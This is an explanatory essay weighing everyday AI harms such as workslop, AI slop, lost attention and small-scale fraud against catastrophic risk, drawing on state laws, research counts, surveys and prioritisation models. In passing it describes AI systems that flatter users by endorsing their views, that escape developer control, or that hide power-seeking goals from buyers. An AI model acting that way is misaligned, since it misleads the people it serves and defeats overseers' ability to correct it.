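# Everyday harms from AI: wasted time, weakened attention and small-scale fraud, weighed against catastrophic risk

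## What everyday harms from AI are

Everyday harms from AI are losses that are small for each person or event, such as a wasted hour or a minor fraud, even if the total is large. They come from systems that produce text, images, voices and video on request at almost no cost to the user. They are also called sub-catastrophic harms, to distinguish them from catastrophic risk, which is the chance of an outcome with mass deaths or damage on a national or global scale. Researchers, journalists and legislators disagree about how much attention these small losses deserve compared with a small chance of a very large one.

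An office worker can run into three everyday harms from AI in a single day. In the morning, a colleague sends her a twelve-page report on a supplier that a chatbot wrote and the colleague never read through. The prose is clean, but the delivery times on page four contradict those on page nine, and she needs until lunch to find out which are right. On the bus home, she opens a video app for five minutes and looks up forty minutes later, after watching one AI-generated clip after another of animals rescuing each other from floods. Then, in the queue at the grocery store, she gets a text saying that a parcel is stuck at a shipping facility because its address is incomplete, with a link to correct it. She is waiting for a parcel, so she opens the link and stops only when the page asks for her card number. The worker is fictional, but the text is a common type. *Scammers Are Hijacking Holiday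 Deliveries With Fake Texts* (Collier, 2026) describes one with the same story about the address and a warning that the package might be sent back.

She has lost a morning and most of a bus ride, and spent a minute worrying. Whether that is a small harm depends on whether "small" means small for each person or event, as in the definition above, or small in total. A harm can easily be small for each person but large in total. Suppose a fake delivery text reaches 100 million phones and takes up ten seconds of each owner's time. Together, those seconds come to about 278,000 hours, or nearly 140 years of full-time work. Whether it makes sense to add them up like that, and to compare the total with a different kind of loss, is called the problem of aggregation, and a good part of the dispute is about this problem.

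The definition also leaves out a lot of what people mean by "present" or "current" harms from AI. If police arrest a man because a face-recognition system matched him to the wrong photograph, the harm is far short of a catastrophe, but it is not small for him. Arguments about AI's present harms often group wrongful arrests with wasted mornings, although the two call for different remedies and rest on different evidence.

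### Cheap to make, costly to receive

The report, the feed and the text have a common cause. AI has made messages easier and cheaper to produce, but recipients still need about as much effort to read, check or resist them.

Some of these harms predate AI. Email is much quicker and cheaper than a letter, but Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, points out that it also brought a profusion of low-value messages that spill into evenings and weekends. The library photocopier let students copy articles far faster than their parents could, but they didn't read or understand them any faster. Email and the photocopier made documents easier to send and copy, but somebody still had to write them. That effort worked as a crude filter, since few people would spend a day on a report they thought worthless, and a reader could take a well-made document as a sign that its author had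 given the subject some thought.

AI slop is low-value AI-generated material that people publish or send in bulk. Kommers et al. (2026) do not think slop can be strictly defined, but *Why Slop Matters* lists three typical features. Slop takes far less effort to make than the same output would take without AI, its makers can mass-produce it, and it has what the paper calls superficial competence, as in a work memo with good grammar and little substance. This last feature may waste the most time for the recipient, because she can delete a badly written report after one paragraph but has to read a fluent one to the end before she knows it is useless. A document like this is usually called workslop when it arrives as finished work and leaves her to check, repair or redo it.

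Suppose a scammer sending fake texts makes $200 from one recipient in every 100,000. Each text earns a fifth of a cent on average, so sending another is profitable as long as it costs less than that. If each recipient spends ten seconds on the text, together they lose about 278 hours, which the scammer doesn't take into account. Anything that makes the texts cheaper to write or more convincing makes it profitable to send more of them.

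The feed fits the pattern less well. The worker picks up the phone herself, and she may have enjoyed some of the clips. Her burden is the effort of resisting, which is harder to observe and easier to dispute than the effort of checking. Recipients can also use AI themselves. A spam filter can catch the text, and a chatbot can summarise the report, though somebody still has to find out which delivery times are right. So the asymmetry is a matter of degree, and it could narrow.

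Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it an externality. If an employee saves two hours by having AI write a report and a colleague spends three hours repairing it, the firm loses an hour, even though the first employee made a sensible choice for his own schedule.

Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For one recipient of the scammer's text, it is $200 times one in 100,000, or a fifth of a cent, so a single message is little cause for worry. The same calculation applies to disasters, but there the result can depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows well. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the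 engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 launches. The expected loss per launch was therefore 0.00007 lives by the managers' figure and about 0.07 by the engineers', a thousandfold difference.

Attribution means working out how much of a harm AI caused, compared with what would have happened without it. Criminals were sending fake delivery texts well before chatbots could write them, so only the additional texts and victims count as harm from AI. Harms to attention and mood are harder to attribute. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who grows more isolated while using an AI assistant. The order of events doesn't show whether the assistant contributed to the isolation, the user turned to it because he was already isolated, or both.

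### Where legislators draw the upper line

Everyday harms have no legal definition, but American states have recently written down what counts as catastrophic. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became effective on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

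- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

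New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same thresholds, single-incident condition and list, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

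The figure of 50 is a political choice. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records that the original version of New York's law set its "critical harm" threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured. A draft of SB 53 analysed by a California Assembly committee also used 100. Both 50 and 100 are far below what researchers usually mean by catastrophic risk. An incident with 51 serious injuries would count as catastrophic in California despite being very small on a national scale.

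For everyday harms, the words "single incident" matter more than the number of casualties. Five million people who lose $200 each lose $1 billion in total, and a few more victims would push that over California's property threshold. But if they lose it to thousands of separate scams, no single incident comes near the threshold. If human criminals ran the scams and used AI only to write the messages, the condition about human oversight probably excludes the scams too. An AI system that ran one enormous swindle on its own could in principle qualify, because the statutory list of crimes includes theft by false pretense, but no court has had to decide whether such a campaign is one incident or millions. Lost hours seem to fall outside the definition altogether, because an hour of someone's attention is not property in any ordinary sense.

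Older and narrower laws cover some of the harms below the line. Taking $200 by deception is a crime whether or not a chatbot wrote the text. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with issues such as bias and discrimination. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making among the other subjects states have taken up. New York has separate rules for chatbots and for disclosing synthetic media, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A disclosure rule might one day put a label on the worker's flood videos. Her lost morning fits none of these categories, and it is hard to imagine a statute that would cover it, so dealing with it falls to her employer.

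### The dispute

The idea that AI might mostly waste people's time had entered public debate by April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when the journalist Derek Thompson published "AI Is a Waste of Time" in *The Atlantic*. In the passage reprinted in NextDraft's *We're All Wasted*, Thompson observes that economists tend to picture a new technology adding to output, and have more trouble modelling one that both saves and wastes time. He had used the same laptop to research the essay and to put off writing it. According to the summary in WBUR's *Most people use AI as a toy, even if it scares them* (2023), he describes time-wasting uses as a key part of how any technology develops. His later essay, "The End of Thinking", is gloomier. In the lines quoted in duncan.dev's *The end of thinking*, he fears that people will let their minds go slack while they wait for a super-intelligent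 machine.

A much louder dispute began the following month, with little mention of wasted time. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signers including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, questions whether the threat is as pressing as a pandemic still under way or a war that had made nuclear conflict imminent. It argues that industry leaders who truly expected current systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone should shut down their data centres.

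In June the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* joined the debate with two objections to doomsday talk. Such talk feeds a race between nations, which benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Price and Connelly answered that people can worry about two things at once. Their sharper complaint was about the burden of proof. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and they thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule out an AI catastrophe. In August *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) took the middle position that present harms deserve discussion as well.

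Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, list present harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. Only the wage theft clearly resembles an everyday harm, because it takes a little money from each of many people. They come close to describing another when they call synthetic text a pollutant that makes reliable information harder to find, but their case depends mainly on injuries that are serious for each victim.

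Much of the dispute was over whether talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening. There is little evidence that it does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported, partly because current harms kept their place in policy and public debate while interest in extinction grew. Official attention has since moved both away from extreme risks and toward them. At the 2025 Paris summit, policymakers turned away from existential risk (the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), a shift that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* considered good for the time being. In September of that year, however, California enacted SB 53.

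Li and colleagues argue that safety work neglects harms that build up through repeated use, because a disaster is easier to picture and a single bad answer is easier to test for. They do not rank these harms above extinction, and argue only that a harm should not get less attention because it is hard to see. People who put catastrophe first usually argue from the size of the possible loss, as Price and Connelly do. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-ten-million chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 800 lives.

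Others doubt that everyday and catastrophic harms are separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing systems could worsen existential threats that have other sources. Price and Connelly themselves suggest that if addictive algorithms are feeding a mental health crisis, every other threat becomes harder to deal with. On this view, wasted time matters mainly because a distracted public will fail to act on larger problems later.

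The remaining position, and the calmest, is that AI is a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", as Thompson (2026) recounts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. If they are right, the fake delivery text probably belongs with junk mail and email spam, which people never got rid of but learned to live with.

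## The view that everyday harms are given too little weight

Some critics say that researchers, companies and governments overlook everyday harms. Others also blame talk of extinction for this neglect. The evidence of neglect is fairly good for the effects of long-term AI use on attention and skill, and weaker for fraud. There is some evidence that extinction talk is not to blame, but it comes mostly from opinion surveys, which are a poor guide to where money and working hours go.

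### Why slow harms are easy to miss

Li and colleagues, three computer scientists at Arizona State University, argue that when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents, people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use. They call this the Trajectory Neglect Thesis. The trajectory is that history, meaning what someone asked and in what order, what the system remembered, and how the person changed along the way.

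To illustrate, Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is kind, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read any one of them could pass it. Over many sessions, though, the assistant keeps endorsing the same interpretation in terms the user already accepts, and he finds it harder to consider any other. They claim only that the usual tests would miss this case, not that it is common.

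Proponents of this view trace the neglect to salience (how readily something gets noticed), attribution and measurement. Disasters are easy to picture, and a dangerous answer is a text that anyone can copy and inspect, but there is no such record when someone slowly stops trusting their own judgement.

Attributing these harms to AI is difficult for the same reason as in the case of the isolated user described earlier. Li and colleagues cite a four-week experiment in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but because they chose how much to use it, this doesn't show that the chatbot caused them.

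A test of a chatbot's answers needs a target behaviour and a scoring rule. To test its effect on people, researchers must also decide which outcome matters, how many months to follow it and whom to compare users with. An average can hide a minority who fare badly, but a researcher who checks enough subgroups will eventually find one that appears harmed by chance. A manager can assign a reproducible failure to a team straight away, but has no obvious way to schedule work on a suspected harm that takes two years to observe.

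Li and colleagues claim less than the name of their thesis suggests. They don't rank slow harms above extinction, assume that the two are equally severe, or treat every change in a user as damage. AI companions, for instance, can relieve loneliness for a while. They seem right to reject the inference that a system is safe for years of use because testers found no unacceptable reply in a sample. But their position paper has no data on how much attention any harm receives, so it gives reasons to expect neglect without showing that it exists.

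Their explanation also fits gradual harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, better than it fits small-scale fraud. A fake delivery text arrives at a specific time, and if it works, the loss appears on a bank statement. If police and companies neglect such frauds, it is probably because each case is too small to be worth pursuing.

Carlini (2025), a security researcher, wrote the essay *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He expects companies to give AI systems work they can't do reliably, because the systems are cheap, never tire and never object. He expects the systems to then make millions of mistakes that are individually small but massive in total. He finds "a billion dollars of harm dispersed across a few hundred million people" entirely plausible. He is not especially afraid of a single failure that costs billions, because he presumes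 that firms will guard against it.

Institutions tend to respond to the size of a single event rather than to the total of many small ones, and much of the case for taking everyday harms more seriously rests on this. A company that lost a billion dollars in one afternoon would hold an inquiry. If the same loss were spread over 300 million people, each would lose about $3. Most wouldn't notice, and nobody would hire a lawyer to recover it.

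Carlini presents the billion as a possibility, not an estimate, and some people in his examples, such as tenants and job applicants whom a faulty model rejects, lose much more than $3. The total also leaves out benefits, so people who lose $3 each are still better off if the same systems save them $50 each.

He does not object to people worrying about extinction. He places it on the same spectrum as the small mistakes, but further along, where models are much more capable. He thinks extinction is less likely and would come later, so he considers work on near-term harms one of the best ways to prepare for it. He argues that people will listen to a warning about losing their jobs, and that the policies they accept can be extended. He says this could fail if AI improves too fast for people to learn from the smaller harms, or if society gets used to them.

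### Counting papers, model cards and annual reports

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this neglect. It focuses on deskilling, the loss of skills that people hand over to AI, and addiction to chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard collected the technical reports, system cards and similar documents that companies published between 2022 and 2025 for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They searched these for keywords and read each passage to check that the word had the relevant sense. The documents hardly mentioned deskilling or addiction. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern throughout, and weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years of that period.

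They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences. These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Ten papers, or roughly one safety paper in 200, dealt with cognitive and mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

Keyword counts are crude, and this one probably missed some relevant papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard had too many papers to check by hand, so they narrowed their search terms to avoid false hits. Their keywords don't include sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which is close to the harm in the story of the quarrel. But the gap is too wide for missed papers to explain. Even if the search missed nine relevant papers for every one it caught, the true figure would be 100, or about one safety paper in 20.

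The choice of conferences is a more serious problem, because people who study attention and skill often publish elsewhere. The evidence on deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves review includes a study of endoscopists in a medical journal and a survey of office workers from a human-computer interaction conference. They did check one conference that welcomes critical and human-centred work, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and saw similar trends. The count is therefore good evidence that machine-learning researchers neglect these harms, but weaker evidence that scientists in general do.

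The count also does not cover extinction. False information and discrimination, which are present harms too, dominated the conferences. Malicious use, which includes biological and nuclear weapons, came well behind them, and Chalkidis and Søgaard left loss of control over AI out of their comparison. They found that some present harms get far more attention than others.

They suggest five reasons, and admit that these rest largely on their own impressions:

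- Companies work on the risks that the law obliges them to address.
- They also work on what makes a product pleasant and trustworthy, whereas an assistant that told people to log off would cost them business.
- Hate speech or a violent image is there on the screen to identify, while a weakening memory is hard to spot early.
- Researchers under pressure to publish choose problems on which they can expect quick progress.
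- Industry has the money, computers and talent, so academics tend to follow its agenda.

The reasons about visibility and quick progress overlap with Li and colleagues' points about salience and measurement. The reasons about law and profit are different, because better measurement methods would not remove them.

A subject can be rare in the literature because it is rare in life. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, therefore compared what experts worry about with what has gone wrong. For developers' worries they used model cards, the information sheets that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They went through about 460,000 cards and extracted 37,401 mentions of risk. For researchers' worries they took the 967 entries then in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection drawn from published frameworks. For actual harm they used 869 incidents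 in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports. They sorted all of this into the same seven categories, mostly with the help of a language model. Four of the categories bear on everyday harms:

| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
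| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Developers seem to overlook these harms, although this is partly because they write little about risk in general. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, about 85% contained nothing of substance there, usually because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. Researchers gave malicious use only modestly less weight than its share of incidents, 17% against 22%.

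The order is reversed for overreliance, which researchers mention more often than news reports do. Rao and colleagues interpret this as foresight, arguing that slow harms are hard to trace and seldom make headlines. They may be right, but the harm could also simply be uncommon, and a database built from news reports can't show which explanation is correct. The same reporting bias affects fraud. The database includes a deepfake scam that cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars, but journalists are much less likely to report a $200 loss, so it probably contains few small frauds.

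Large companies acknowledge fraud more than the model cards would suggest. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Among the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged none. Discrimination ranked first at 41%, and fraud and scams ranked third at 29%. Only 6% mentioned overreliance.

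Companies paid even less attention to most of the risks in catastrophic scenarios. Of the 100 largest, 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities and 2% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals. None mentioned a race between developers at the expense of safety, although a panel of AI risk experts had judged that to be among the most severe risks. The exception was weapons and cyberattacks, which 35% acknowledged, but that category includes both cheap malware and biological weapons. On this evidence, big companies are about seven times as likely to mention AI fraud as dangerous capabilities, which counts against the view that catastrophe gets all the attention.

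Saeri and colleagues say their results fit companies' known habit of reporting what threatens their own finances and leaving out harms that fall on the public. In the sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to AI fraud, 49% of the large companies acknowledged it, against 14% in moderately vulnerable sectors. A bank may have to refund a customer who has lost money to a scammer, but an app maker isn't charged for the time its users lose. This is another example of externalities, and it would explain the gap between fraud and overreliance even if concern about extinction played no part.

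A company's public documents may leave out risks it manages and include risks it does nothing about. The sample includes only listed companies, so it also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose views on everyday harms and catastrophe matter more than those of most companies.

Lost time is missing from all these counts. The 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues used come from the MIT repository, which now combines 74 frameworks. The list has entries for environmental harm, the devaluation of human creativity and even the welfare of AI systems, but none for the hours people spend checking and repairing other people's AI output. If a company complained of workslop in its annual report, a coder would have to put the complaint under unreliable systems or false information, or leave it out. The omission may be the plainest sign of neglect in this research, but it may also mean that the people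 who wrote the frameworks considered wasted time and thought it too minor to list.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The stronger charge is that concern about extinction takes attention away from harms that are already happening. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial made this charge, and a week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought that AI safety advocates were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that by then the question of extinction had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. The critics reason that officials have limited time, so the time they spend on one subject leaves less for the rest. But concern about extinction could also draw attention to other harms, because someone who starts to worry about one danger of a technology may become more alert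 to its others.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic and not in tone.

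Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter, though not every experiment asked all three questions. The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing extinction, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June.

If worry about extinction crowds out other worries, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. In February they raised AI's perceived capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The only sign of crowding out came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the May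 result had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In June, with a larger sample, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. Whichever headlines they had read, people in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

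This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to bias, misinformation and job losses, the immediate harms that worried them most. It doesn't show whether years of such headlines would, or whether the same is true of wasted time and weakened attention.

A more basic problem is that ratings don't make participants choose between risks, so someone who gives extinction a nine can give bias a nine as well. A foundation with $10 million can't spend all of it on both, a researcher who works on one problem this year isn't working on another, and a committee with a single afternoon has to choose a subject for its hearing. Critics of extinction talk are mostly complaining about choices like these, which public concern influences only loosely.

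Extinction has not captured the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. The strongest themes were jobs and children. Online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the famous 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in August 2025, after news reports of suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who take extinction seriously, but they recommend, much as Carlini does, campaigning on more familiar worries to win support for rules that would also cover catastrophe. Unemployment and the death of a child are not small harms, however, so these findings don't show that the public is anxious about slop or petty fraud.

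The patchy evidence on funding doesn't suggest that concern about extinction has crowded out work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the argument about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work focused on present harms. These are only a few grants, and they might have been larger without the talk of extinction. They also paid mainly for work on bias and rights, not on wasted time.

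The critics have a better case when it comes to research papers, which are a rough guide to how staff spend their time. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five leading AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on work done before a model's release, meaning alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) and testing. They gave less attention over time to problems that arise in use, such as bias. The paper found significant gaps in research on persuasive and addictive features, misinformation and finance, all of which bear on everyday harms.

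Fear of catastrophe would probably produce this result if it were drawing researchers away from present harms, but so would companies simply following their commercial interests. Alignment work serves those interests too, because it includes making a chatbot helpful and polite as well as stopping it from doing something terrible. Chalkidis and Søgaard give five reasons for the neglect of deskilling and addiction, none of which concerns extinction.

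Government actions support both sides of the argument. Of the four round tables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk, such as misuse and loss of control, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms. Two days before the summit, however, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses alongside the more extreme dangers. The American state laws described earlier are similarly mixed.

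Addiction and deskilling have had very little of this attention. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, no country's AI rules dealt with them directly until China announced measures in 2026 that include limits on time spent with human-like chatbots and reminders to users that they are talking to a machine. Elsewhere, the main competitor for legislators' attention seems to have been economic growth rather than the risk of extinction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 set out to remove regulation to win a race with other countries, and that November the European Commission proposed to delay parts of the EU's AI Act and relax companies' duty to teach their staff about AI.

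Researchers could better measure which risks lawmakers attend to. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) builds on a project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents by how fully each one covers each of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. To count as good coverage, a document needs several sentences and specific references to the risk. Researchers could use scores like these from successive years to check whether coverage of fraud or overreliance falls as coverage of catastrophe rises. They would need to allow for a gap in the underlying archive, which usually leaves out laws that aren't specifically about AI, because ordinary fraud law applies when someone loses $200 to a fake text. The hours lost to workslop would again have no category of their own.

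Even clear proof that work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on everyday harms would not show that anyone had made a mistake, because that depends on how large the catastrophic risk is. If there is a substantial chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity within a few decades, moving some money and staff away from smaller harms is sensible. If the chance is negligible, spending money to reduce it is a waste even when this takes nothing from work on fraud or attention, because the money could have gone to malaria or road safety.

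## The view that catastrophic risk should come first

People who put catastrophe first rarely deny that everyday harms are real, but they think the next dollar or researcher would do more good preventing a disaster. They argue that a disaster would be enormous and irreversible and could prevent future generations from existing, while other people are already working on the smaller harms. If the chance of disaster over the next decade or two is near 1%, this is a good argument for spending far more on catastrophic risk than governments do now. It is a weaker argument for spending less on everyday harms, because the extra money could come from elsewhere.

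### Size, irreversibility and existing incentives

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts loss of control over advanced AI at the top of its list. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation. The guide cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5% or more.

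Another reason to put catastrophic risk first is that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Everyday harms leave time to do so. If a new kind of fake delivery text fools ten thousand people in March, phone companies may be filtering it by May. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty, is the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes.

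Wiener thinks people neglect rare disasters because they have no experience of one to call to mind, and because huge numbers of deaths numb them. Li and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that disasters are easy to picture. Both could be right about different people. Wiener expects experts to worry about such risks more than the public does, and Trippenbach and colleagues did find that messages about extinction failed to move the public.

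Longtermists hold that helping future generations should be a key moral priority, and that the people alive today are only a small part of what is at stake. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Counting only people alive today, the second is about 1% worse. But if 1% survived, civilisation could recover and last another 100 million years, which at one generation per century would mean a million more generations. Future people can't vote or buy anything today, so governments and businesses have little reason to look after them.

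Many people already have reasons to fight everyday harms. Fraud is a crime, banks may have to refund the victims, and employers pay for the time their staff lose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* adds that companies protect their brands and politicians want votes. Google took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The same year, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

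This part of the argument applies best to workslop, where one firm often employs both the author and the recipient. It applies poorly to attention, because the company that could shorten the worker's forty minutes of flood videos makes money from that viewing.

Incentives to prevent catastrophe have gaps too. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab races because it reasons that the others will race regardless and that it may be safer than they are. Some people expect the market to solve the problem, since nobody would buy a cleaning robot that tried to overpower its owner, but 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues that buyers can't avoid such a product if the system is good at hiding its goals.

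### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

A large problem isn't always the best one to work on, because thousands of people may be working on it already or nobody may know how to solve it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

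These are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars doubles a million-dollar budget but hardly changes a billion-dollar one.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that people can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. On this scale, sparing American teachers five minutes of red tape a day scores 6 for importance, the same as lowering the risk of extinction by 0.0001%, or one in a million.

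The test can favour either side. The table uses the 80,000 Hours scales, but its inputs are invented except for the $1 billion. That figure is roughly 80,000 Hours' estimate of yearly spending on AI alignment and control.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI: a 1% risk, $1 billion a year spent, doubling that solves 1% | 14 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
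| Workslop: costs $100 billion a year, $1 million spent, doubling that solves 10% | 8 | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Workslop: the same, but with $100 million already spent | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

An extra dollar spent on reducing workslop does ten times as much good as one spent on preventing extinction if the world spends $1 million a year on workslop, but only a tenth as much if it spends $100 million. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would add two points to the top row.

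People on both sides can argue that their problem is neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control, while Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost no safety papers on deskilling or addiction. But low spending on a problem is a reason to work on it only if others have ignored it for bad reasons, and a firm that spends nothing on preventing workslop may have worked out that it loses very little from it.

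80,000 Hours admits that the results depend on people's values and on how they define a problem. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising areas within global health. Similarly, an advocate could make everyday harms look more pressing by choosing one cheap measure against fraud, or less pressing by lumping fraud together with every wasted hour on the internet.

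### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much income a society should give up to make extinction less likely. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. After a period of ten years, in the main version, there is a single moment of danger. People who survive it enjoy the rest of their lives, and the main version puts no value on future generations. Spending is at its best level when another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. This gives

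s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, η is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. Jones uses a low figure of 0.01 for η, and 1% for δ. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

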